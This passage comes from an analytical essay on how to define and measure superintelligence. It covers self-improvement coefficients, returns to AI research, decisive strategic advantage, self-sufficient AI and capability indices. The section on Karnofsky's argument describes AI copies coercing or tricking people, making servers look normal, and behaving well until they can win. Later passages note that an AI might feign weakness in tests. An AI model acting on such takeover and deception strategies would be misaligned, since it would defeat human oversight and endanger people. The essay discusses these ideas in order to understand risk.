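There is a stranger problem at the lower end, where an almost worthless improvement can produce an enormous coefficient. Because the index $C$ is a geometric mean, a zero on any axis makes it zero, and most existing agents would score zero for self-revision. If an agent scores 0.6 on every other axis, raising its self-revision score from 0 to 0.01 raises $C$ from 0 to about 0.32, more than half of what it would be with 0.6 on every axis.

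Levels 3 and 4 also require the coefficient to reach a threshold. Chojecki gives default values for nearly all the other requirements, but says only that this threshold must be positive and that the auditors must publish it in advance. A developer that ran its own audit could set it low enough to pass. Whether an agent reaches the threshold also depends on prices. If the cost of computing halves, an agent whose only expense is computing gets twice the coefficient for the same improvement.

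Nobody has applied the scale to a real system. Chojecki leaves the tests to future papers, and his experiments use synthetic data to show what a report might look like. The synthetic results include an ordinary agent with an index of 0.40 and a self-revision score of zero, although his formula would give it an index of zero.

### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

Chojecki also offers a proof of something close to Good's claim. According to the theorem, a "baby AGI" that improves itself fast enough will become a full AGI and then a superintelligence, after a finite amount of spending and in a finite time. It has six assumptions:

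1. The coefficient, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, keeps rising, and fast enough to get as close to 1 as you like after finite spending.
2. Spending never falls below some positive rate.
3. Every axis that is still below its required level rises by at least a fixed amount per unit spent.
4. The agent keeps passing both closure tests.
5. It keeps finding useful tools and revisions at some positive rate.
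6. Wherever its lead over human experts is still too small, the lead grows by at least a fixed amount per unit spent.

The conclusion depends mainly on the third and sixth assumptions. If an agent has a planning score of 0.7 and gains at least 0.001 for every $1,000 it spends, it will reach 0.9 after spending at most $200,000. People who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion doubt precisely that improvement will continue at some minimum rate until agents surpass the best human experts.

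Although the first assumption is the only one about self-improvement speeding up, the proof uses it only to show that the overall index rises far enough. The assumption also can't be true as written, because if the coefficient never fell, the index would rise at least linearly forever and eventually pass 1, which is impossible. Requiring the coefficient to rise only until the agent reaches its target would fix this. Even then, the fifth assumption is too weak, because level 5 requires an innovation score of 0.8 and a positive rate of innovation doesn't guarantee that.

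The theorem is still useful as a list of things that would have to go right, but it gives people who doubt they will no reason to change their minds.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Economists who study research have a simpler way to state the condition that Good left out. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, progress can be rapid and sustained only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the quality of the software. Otherwise, progress slows down as soon as it begins. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

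Let $E$ be all the research effort so far and $S$ the quality of AI software, measured by how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing. Suppose that, in suitable units,

$$S=E^{\,r}.$$

The exponent $r$ is called the returns to research effort. To double $S$, the total effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

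$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last.

When $r=1.2$, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and when $r=0.8$, it takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two months when $r=1.2$ and nearly two and a half years when $r=0.8$. When $r=1$, every doubling takes the same time.

This condition avoids two weaknesses of Chojecki's coefficient. The scale for software quality is not capped at 1, and the critical value of $r$ follows from arithmetic, so no auditor has to choose it. The condition also separates acceleration from improvement, whereas a positive $\kappa$ shows only that an agent is getting better.

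Progress can still be fast when $r$ is below 1. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 but the first doubling takes only two months, because AI has just added an enormous number of researchers. Software would then become 32 times better in about 15 months, even though every doubling took longer than the last. Progress this fast could matter as much for safety policy as an explosion would.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives reasons to expect a fast start. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Using central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier research, they calculate that AI progress would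 be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress. In the simple formula above, this requires the first doubling to take about two months at $r=1.2$, or under six months at $r=1.9$.

### What the estimates of r are worth

To estimate $r$ from history, researchers divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. The results vary a good deal:

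| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, using numbers of published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, using numbers of published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency and the growth of AI companies' staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the first two estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, but don't trust them very much. Counting papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that many language models now use. The output figures are average growth rates, which hide any speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of what people call software progress might really be better training data. If so, more AI researchers might not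 produce proportionally more progress.

A more serious problem is that research needs experiments, which require computing. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which research effort depends on both the number of researchers and the amount of computing, with computing accounting for two thirds. If the number of researchers doubles while computing stays the same, research effort rises only by a factor of $2^{1/3}\approx1.26$. This divides the effective $r$ by three, so even the highest estimate in the table falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and each doubling would take about 1.5 times as long as the last.

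It is unclear whether computing is such a tight constraint. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found in its main analysis that researchers and computing could substitute for each other fairly easily. But according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot drive an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments can predict some large-scale results, but nobody knows how widely this holds.

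The newest estimate, in the last row, is from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He objects to treating quality and quantity as interchangeable, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore requires AI to become both more *efficient*, doing more research per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and more *capable*, able to do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing has to cover more and more tasks.

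The efficiency estimate is a ratio of two growth rates. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an $r$ of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. That gives returns of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

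Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This agrees with Forethought's estimate of a roughly even chance, but the figure is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, the constraint that could push $r$ below 1.

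His range for efficiency alone includes both slowing and accelerating progress. At 0.45, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last, and at 2.52 it would take 0.66 times as long. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, more than all the other inputs combined.

AI companies could narrow this range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, to test the extent to which computing limits progress. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A company could also hold its computing fixed and measure how long each doubling of software efficiency takes, but if $r$ is 1.07, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last.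 It would take many doublings to distinguish this from ordinary variation, and by then the software would already be hundreds of times more efficient.

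## Definitions by prevailing over rivals or surviving without people

Some researchers define superintelligence by the conflicts it could win. A company that knew its returns to research effort were above 1 would expect its software to improve faster and faster, but it still wouldn't know whether the resulting AI could overpower anyone.

The argument for defining these systems by whether they could win a conflict is that the danger to the losing side depends on who wins, and hardly at all on which abilities the winner used. An AI that could defeat every government would be just as dangerous if it were bad at rotating shapes or folding laundry. If people could always switch an AI off, it might be fairly safe even with perfect scores on every mental ability. A definition based on winning also needs no list of tasks and no weights, so uneven abilities are much less of a problem for it, since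 any mix of strengths counts if it is enough to win.

### A lead large enough to dominate the world

This idea is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The holder could be an AI, or a company or state that controls one.

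The holder of such an advantage might use it to create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The holder might also hold back. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world with them. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the things that hold people back in such a position wouldn't hold back an AI. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might be willing to.

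World domination is a very demanding threshold. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from both present and future attacks. An AI that wiped out most of humanity and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so a safety policy based only on this threshold would miss that catastrophe.

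### Winning by numbers

Bostrom's examples involve AI with abilities far beyond any person's, such as inventing weapons that no army could resist. Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, if it could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer and there were enough copies of it.

There would be many copies because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose training takes $10^{30}$ operations and one copy needs $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computers that trained the model could then run one copy for $10^{30}/10^{14}=10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, which builds on a report by Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, is several hundred million copies. That is over a thousand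 times the number of people who work for Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky thinks that unplugging the servers would make things harder for the AIs but wouldn't stop them. They could get people to rent property for them through payment, tricks or threats, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. They could also wait until they had a real chance of winning, as rebels do in most revolutions, and behave well in the meantime while people installed them in factories, vehicles and weapons.

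Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, since he is arguing only about whether they could. He dismisses the hope that many companies and governments with their own AI would keep each other in check, because he thinks the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against that of people. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs are all on the same side. If half of them fought for their owners, the advantage in numbers would largely disappear.

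His argument still implies that a definition based on winning has to specify how many copies of a model are running and what they control, because the same model might be harmless as a thousand copies and overwhelming as a billion. Astra's chances in a conflict would depend on its hardware, much as its ARC-AGI-3 scores depended on its harness.

### Better strategy than the best human groups

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post from February 2025 or earlier, tries to identify the abilities that decide who wins. It proposes tracking "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. The relevant abilities are those of outstanding chief executives, generals and statesmen. They include predicting what people and organisations will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several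 years while adapting plans to changing circumstances.

Most definitions of AGI include abilities that don't matter for the danger. For example, an AI that can pay somebody to solve a Rubik's cube doesn't need to be able to solve it with its own hands. The post expects extreme danger from AI agents no sooner than they reach human level in strategy, and probably soon afterwards. It considers humanity to have lost once people build a strategically superhuman agent whose goals conflict with theirs and whose powers they can't limit, even if nothing terrible happens for a while.

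The author admits that the post's milestone is about as vague as AGI. One commenter imagined a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with hardly any money, and doubted that its existence would mean humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent wouldn't count, because "strategic action" includes having the resources to act. This answers the objection but makes the term harder to apply, because nobody could tell whether an agent was strategically superhuman without also knowing what resources it had. An agent that didn't qualify might do so as soon as it was given $10 billion.

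Another reader pointed out that people will have AI advisers too. If the best human groups keep improving with AI help, the threshold rises, and AI might never cross it however powerful it becomes. The author agreed that this was possible in principle, but expected AI agents to copy many of the improvements. They couldn't copy some of them, such as devices that connect a human brain to a computer.

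### Moves that people cannot improve on

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more precise idea, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* sets out. An agent is *efficient* relative to you if it never makes an error that you could systematically predict in advance. This applies to what it believes and to what it does:

- *Epistemic efficiency* means that you can't predict the direction of its mistakes. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you couldn't know beforehand that its estimate would be 10% too high. If you could work that out, it could too, and it would already have corrected the estimate.
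- *Instrumental efficiency* means that you can't find a better way for it to get what it wants. Its strategy is always at least as good, by its own standards, as the best one you can think of.

The price of a heavily traded share is an example of the first kind. Prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall by 10% over the next month. A chess program is an example of the second kind relative to ordinary players. When one of its moves looks like a blunder to them, they should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Arbital describes an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain as almost certainly superintelligent.

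Companies fail this test, which is one reason Yudkowsky rejects the popular comparison between companies and superintelligence. A company's share price often jumps when it finally dismisses a chief executive whom many investors had recognized as a mistake for years.

Efficiency is easier to test than most of the ideas in this section. Researchers can ask an AI for a thousand estimates, let experts adjust them before anyone knows the answers, and check whether the adjustments make the estimates more accurate on average. If they do, the AI isn't efficient relative to those experts. To test strategy, researchers can compare how well the AI does alone with how well it does when people can overrule it. Such tests can show that an AI isn't efficient, but they can't prove that it is, since someone might later find an improvement.

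A critic on the same page objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects of AI but necessary for almost none of them. An AI with one silly, predictable bias could still automate most jobs or win a war. This seems right. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee victory, because an efficient agent makes the best use of its options, but they may all be bad. For example, a perfect chess player who starts without a queen will usually lose to a good opponent.

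### Outperforming a whole research field

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Neither definition involves conflict. The paper's co-authors include Legg and Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence formula.

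This definition sets an unusually specific human baseline. The AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish at least about ten times faster. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 person-years of work in those ten years, and the AI would have about a year at most to do better. On tasks where adding people doesn't help, the AI is compared with the best individual.

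The experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a limit like this, the baseline would rise with every new invention, including AI. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no AI could ever outperform them. Fixing the year solves the problem that readers raised about strategically superhuman agents.

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as AI that does no better with help from a large group of people than alone, which is close to Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency. They decided against it partly because it might set the bar much higher and partly because it could suggest that people had become obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, somebody would still have to decide what was worth thinking about.

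Nobody can assemble thirty thousand experts and take away everything invented since 2010, but the history of a problem can partly substitute for that test. If a whole field worked on a problem for more than a decade without solving it, an AI that solves it within months has probably passed the test for that problem. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's systems constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Such a success is strong evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but the definition requires superhuman ability in virtually every domain.

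Outperforming experts is also different from defeating them. In DeepMind's definition, the experts work on the same problem as the AI and don't try to stop it. An opponent in a conflict hides information, attacks weak points and changes its plans in response, and it has today's technology. An AI could therefore meet DeepMind's definition and lose to a government that controls its electricity, or fall short of the definition and win because it was good enough at, for example, cyberattacks and persuasion. Genewein and colleagues do allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, so Karnofsky's population of human-level AIs might also qualify as one if it were well enough organised.

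### What contests can measure

The most direct way to find out who would win is to hold a contest. Contests have practical advantages over benchmarks because nobody needs to know the right answers in advance and the test gets harder whenever the opponents improve.

Chess players have measured relative strength this way for decades with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score is

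$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is $-0.5$ and the expected score is $1/(1+0.316)\approx0.76$, or about 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%.

After each game, the players' ratings change to reflect the result. A's new rating is $R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $K=20$, a player with a 200-point lead gains about 5 points for winning and loses about 15 for losing. The ratings eventually settle where their predictions best match the results.

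A rating is meaningful only within one game and one group of players. A chess rating of 2,800 doesn't measure skill at poker, let alone diplomacy. Adding 500 points to every player's rating wouldn't change the predicted result of any game, so ratings can't measure how strong the group is as a whole.

A single rating also fails when players can't be ranked in a simple order of strength. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each player wins half of its games overall, so all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. This could easily happen with AI systems that attack and defend computer networks, where an attack may work against one kind of defence and fail against another. There may then be no "most powerful AI", because the winner depends on the opponent.

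Unlike chess games, real conflicts also rarely start with equal sides. Evaluators could account for this by measuring the handicap at which each side wins half the time. For example, if an AI attacker wins half the time with a tenth of the defender's computing power, its skill makes up for that tenfold disadvantage. This measure would be more useful for safety than a rating from fair games, since an AI that tried to seize power would probably begin with far fewer resources than its opponents.

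However, the opponents have to be present. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the British institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, so the models overcame a fixed obstacle and not a rival. A live security team might notice the intruder, disconnect machines and change passwords, and it might have an equally good AI to help.

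### An advantage over whom?

Whether an AI meets any definition based on winning depends on what the rest of the world can do. The EA Forum article gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. An advantage may vanish even within a month. A company with an AI that can break into any network may have an enormous advantage, but if its competitors release equally good ones a month later and defenders use them to repair their software, it may lose that advantage even though its AI is as capable as before.

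Rivals may also act before the advantage exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of military superiority that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue opponents in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would have nothing to fear, perhaps because it could locate every submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down every missile. They expect other states to anticipate this and sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. If they are right, rivals could stop an AI project that is technically capable of producing a decisive strategic advantage from ever producing one.

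How easy sabotage would be is disputable, especially if a state hides its data centres or makes rapid progress with the computers it already has. This definition is therefore hard to apply, because deciding whether an AI is superintelligent would first require settling questions about secrecy, geography and military planning.

Conclusive evidence would also come too late for the definition to be useful, because only a takeover would prove that an AI is capable of one. The strength of an unused advantage may never be settled. Eighty years later, people still disagree about whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs, given how much territory and how many soldiers the Soviet Union had already survived losing. Tests before a takeover may also mislead, because an AI with hostile plans would have a reason to look weak. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs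 behave well until they are confident of winning.

A partial solution is to study the possible routes to domination one at a time, as pimpale sets out to do in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Experts can much more easily judge whether AI could make a country's submarines visible than whether it could take over the world. The separate answers then have to be combined carefully. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.9^5\approx41\%$. A list of routes also includes only those people have thought of, and an AI better at strategy than any human group might well find another.

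### AI that could survive without people

In the January 2026 issue of Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra disputed the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI and proposed *self-sufficient AI* as a milestone instead. This is a population of AI systems, together with the machines they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. She doesn't use AI takeover as her milestone, although she is professionally interested in whether it could happen.

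To begin with, the AIs would have to stay switched on. Chips fail, cooling systems leak and power lines come down, so robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power stations, data centres and other robots. In effect, this extends Chojecki's "maintenance closure" from software to all the physical equipment the AIs need.

The AIs would also have to multiply. At first they might make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, they would need more chips. Using today's technology, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines (which print patterns with light), and build data centers and new power stations to run the finished chips.

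To keep growing for long, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. They might also need to prepare for rare disasters, such as solar storms that damage power grids. Cotra concludes that they would eventually have to make scientific discoveries far beyond what people know today.

She acknowledges that a milestone such as "AI systems could take over the world if they were working together" would be more direct. But people disagree about what counts as a takeover. If AIs ran every large company while elected governments stayed in office, only some people would call it a takeover. It is much clearer whether power stations and chip factories would keep running without people. Self-sufficiency is also closely related to the worst kind of takeover, since AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient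 would soon stop working.

Cotra points out that the relationship holds in only one direction. AIs could seize control while they still needed people for physical work, and keep those people alive to do it. They could also become self-sufficient without harming anyone. She therefore argues that safety measures should be in place well before AIs become self-sufficient.

Another weakness of self-sufficiency as a definition of superintelligence is that it depends on more than intelligence. Bacteria can survive and multiply without people, and they aren't intelligent. AI would need great intelligence to be self-sufficient mainly because chips are so hard to make. If the hardware were simple enough to copy itself, a much less capable AI might be self-sufficient. A brilliant AI in a data centre without robots would not be. Cotra offers self-sufficiency as something to forecast, not as a measure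 of intelligence, so the weakness matters little for that purpose.

### Ability and deployment

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. She expected that many people who thought AGI had already arrived would find this forecast absurd. She considers self-sufficiency a good milestone for that reason, since it exposes a disagreement about the future that the word AGI had hidden.

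The forecast covers both what AI will be able to do and what companies will build. An AI might be clever enough to run the entire chip industry through robots, but it wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still ran the mines and power stations. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will automate as quickly as they can once it is possible, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay this by more than a couple of years.

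In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a far longer delay. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving, and his median estimate is 50 years. He has written about robots for years and has seen them spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches around a university campus. They needed no great technical breakthrough, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

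Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week won't replace a worker, however good its software is. Cotra suspects the main obstacle is software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could suddenly make existing robots much more useful.

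How long it takes also depends on how many robots the AIs would need. Cotra mentions a production rate of 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total after $n$ years would be $10{,}000\times(2^n-1)$. It would reach five million in nine years, but 100 million only in the fourteenth. Lee talks about 100 million to a billion robots, and Cotra about millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. This difference alone could decide whether her ten-year forecast is realistic, at least if robots are the route. (She also considers it possible that very advanced AI would skip them and design tiny machines that copy themselves, somewhat as bacteria do.)

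Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers each know how to deal with the quirks of one machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since automating chip production is so profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. But the profit motive is weaker for the thousands of small industries that supply the chip makers, and self-sufficient AI would need those as well.

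### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra concedes that full self-sufficiency would come late, and suggests weaker milestones that may be more useful to policymakers, such as how many people a given population of AIs needs to keep running and how skilled those people must be. An AI that needs thousands of experienced chip engineers depends on people much more than one that could instruct untrained workers through an earpiece.

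Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object. They disagree about how far that number could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra can imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people helping them. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher, because the remaining tasks are spread all over the world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%.

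Lee's forecast for the skill milestone is much closer to Cotra's. He thinks AI could direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Much of his 50-year estimate therefore concerns the last physical tasks, and he has good reasons to expect those to take that long. But an AI could become very dangerous well before robots can do those tasks. Cotra notes that once it needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers would be enough to sustain it.

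Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this number can be tracked without waiting for a conflict. Outsiders could visit power stations and chip factories, count the staff and record which jobs machines have taken over. They could also ask a factory to run for a month with nobody inside, which would show what breaks and who has to come back to repair it. Deciding where the supply chain ends is the hard part, because a chip factory depends on chemical plants, which depend on shipping, and so on through much of the economy. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and update the count every year.

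## Whether intelligence can be measured above the human range

Most definitions of superintelligence depend on how far AI exceeds people in intelligence. Human intelligence tests can't measure this. An IQ of 130 means that a person scored higher than about 98% of a reference group, so a system that outscored the whole group would have no definite IQ. Counting the people AI depends on doesn't require anyone to judge how intelligent the AI is.

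Breadth of knowledge adds another difficulty. Language models know more than any single person across most subjects. When a model answers a hard question correctly, it gets the same score whether it worked the answer out, remembered it, or remembered part of it and worked out the rest.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

One way to rule out memory is to test a model on material that didn't exist when it was trained. The games in ARC-AGI-3 and the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are attempts at this. A model can't remember a proof that nobody has found, but it can still remember methods. A model that has read about every branch of mathematics may notice that a technique from one branch solves a problem in another. People would call this insight in a mathematician, so it isn't obvious that a test should try to exclude it.

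*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) keeps existing questions but rates what each one demands on 18 scales, from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unfamiliar a question is and how much work it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder than one only because there are more chances to make a mistake.

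A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and "no C are D" might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other people's minds. A story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it, might rate 4 for understanding other people's minds and 0 for arithmetic. Five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a rating for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the sample similar ratings, so Zhou and colleagues used it to rate all 16,108 questions, which came from 20 benchmarks.

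They then plot a model's success rate against the level of demand on one scale, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If each of the hardest questions appeared 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

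A model's knowledge and reasoning can improve largely independently. Knowledge depended mostly on the model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improved its logic and mathematics even when it was small. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 69.8% of all the questions right. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and no such training, got 68.3%, apparently because its greater knowledge made up for its weaker reasoning.

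Zhou and colleagues chose their scales in advance, so they can measure one model without comparing it to any other. The *ADELE technical blog* presents fixed scales as an alternative to factor analysis, whose results can change whenever researchers add new models.

This also makes the method promising above the human range, since people don't have to be able to answer the questions. But there were too few very hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, and the strongest of the 15 tested, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024. Measuring the models of late 2026 would require writing questions at level 6 or 7 and defining what makes them harder than level 5. A rater that can't solve a question may also misjudge what it demands.

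### Which people to compare with

Suppose an exam covers 50 subjects and a model scores 80% in each. Whether that is above the human level depends on which people it is compared with. The human scores below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Who takes the exam | Score | The model's 80% is |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult, all subjects | 35% | Much better |
| One specialist, all subjects | 36% | Much better |
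| One specialist, own subject | 75% | Slightly better |
| One specialist with books and software, own subject | 90% | Worse |
| Fifty specialists with books and software, one for each subject | 90% | Worse |
| Humanity as a whole | 100% | Worse |

The second row shows why a single person is a poor comparison for breadth. The specialist gets 75% in one subject and 35% in the other 49, for an average of 36%, hardly more than the median adult. Anything that knows a moderate amount about everything will beat every individual on such an exam. That is little evidence that it could replace any of them, because people consult a cardiologist about heart disease and a lawyer about property law.

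An exam with an answer key written by people cannot show that AI has surpassed humanity as a whole, however hard the questions are, because humanity already scores 100% on it.

Todd thinks that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. One of his readers doubts that any human baseline makes sense, since a mathematician with pencil and paper can do far more than one without, and software adds a similar advantage. The reader considers the choice of tools and time arbitrary, but it is less so if the definition has a purpose. A firm deciding whether to replace its accountants should compare the AI with accountants who have their usual software. A government worried about cyberattacks should compare the AI with a well-equipped team, because that is the threat it would face without AI.

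The choice of questions affects the baseline too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, experts in the subject scored about 81%, and skilled people from other fields scored 22%. The second group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because the test's makers had kept questions that such people usually got wrong. The best models now score about 95%, above the experts, but the 22% exaggerates their lead over everyone else.

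### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models only with each other, so it doesn't require choosing a human baseline. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, so the first and latest models share few useful tests. The index links the tests through models scored on more than one of them.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. For a model $m$ with capability $C_m$ and a benchmark $b$ with difficulty $D_b$,

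$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$, also called discrimination, determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point.

Epoch estimates the tests' difficulties from the models' scores rather than setting them by hand. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. On the easy test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 80%, which puts B 1.39 units above A. On the hard test, B scores 20% and model C scores 50%, which puts C another 1.39 units above B. C is therefore 2.77 units above A, although A and C never took the same test, and the hard test is 2.77 units harder than the easy one. The formula also predicts that C would score 94% on the easy test. With hundreds of models, the scores never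 fit together this neatly, so Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

The curve gives a lot of weight to small gains near the top. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a right answer, and 99% means 99 to 1, so going from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by 5.2. Multiplying even odds by the same amount raises a score from 50% to about 84%, so on benchmarks with equal discrimination, one rise counts as much as the other. Either rise takes about 8 ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but about 21 on a benchmark called WeirdML, because its slope is only 0.08.

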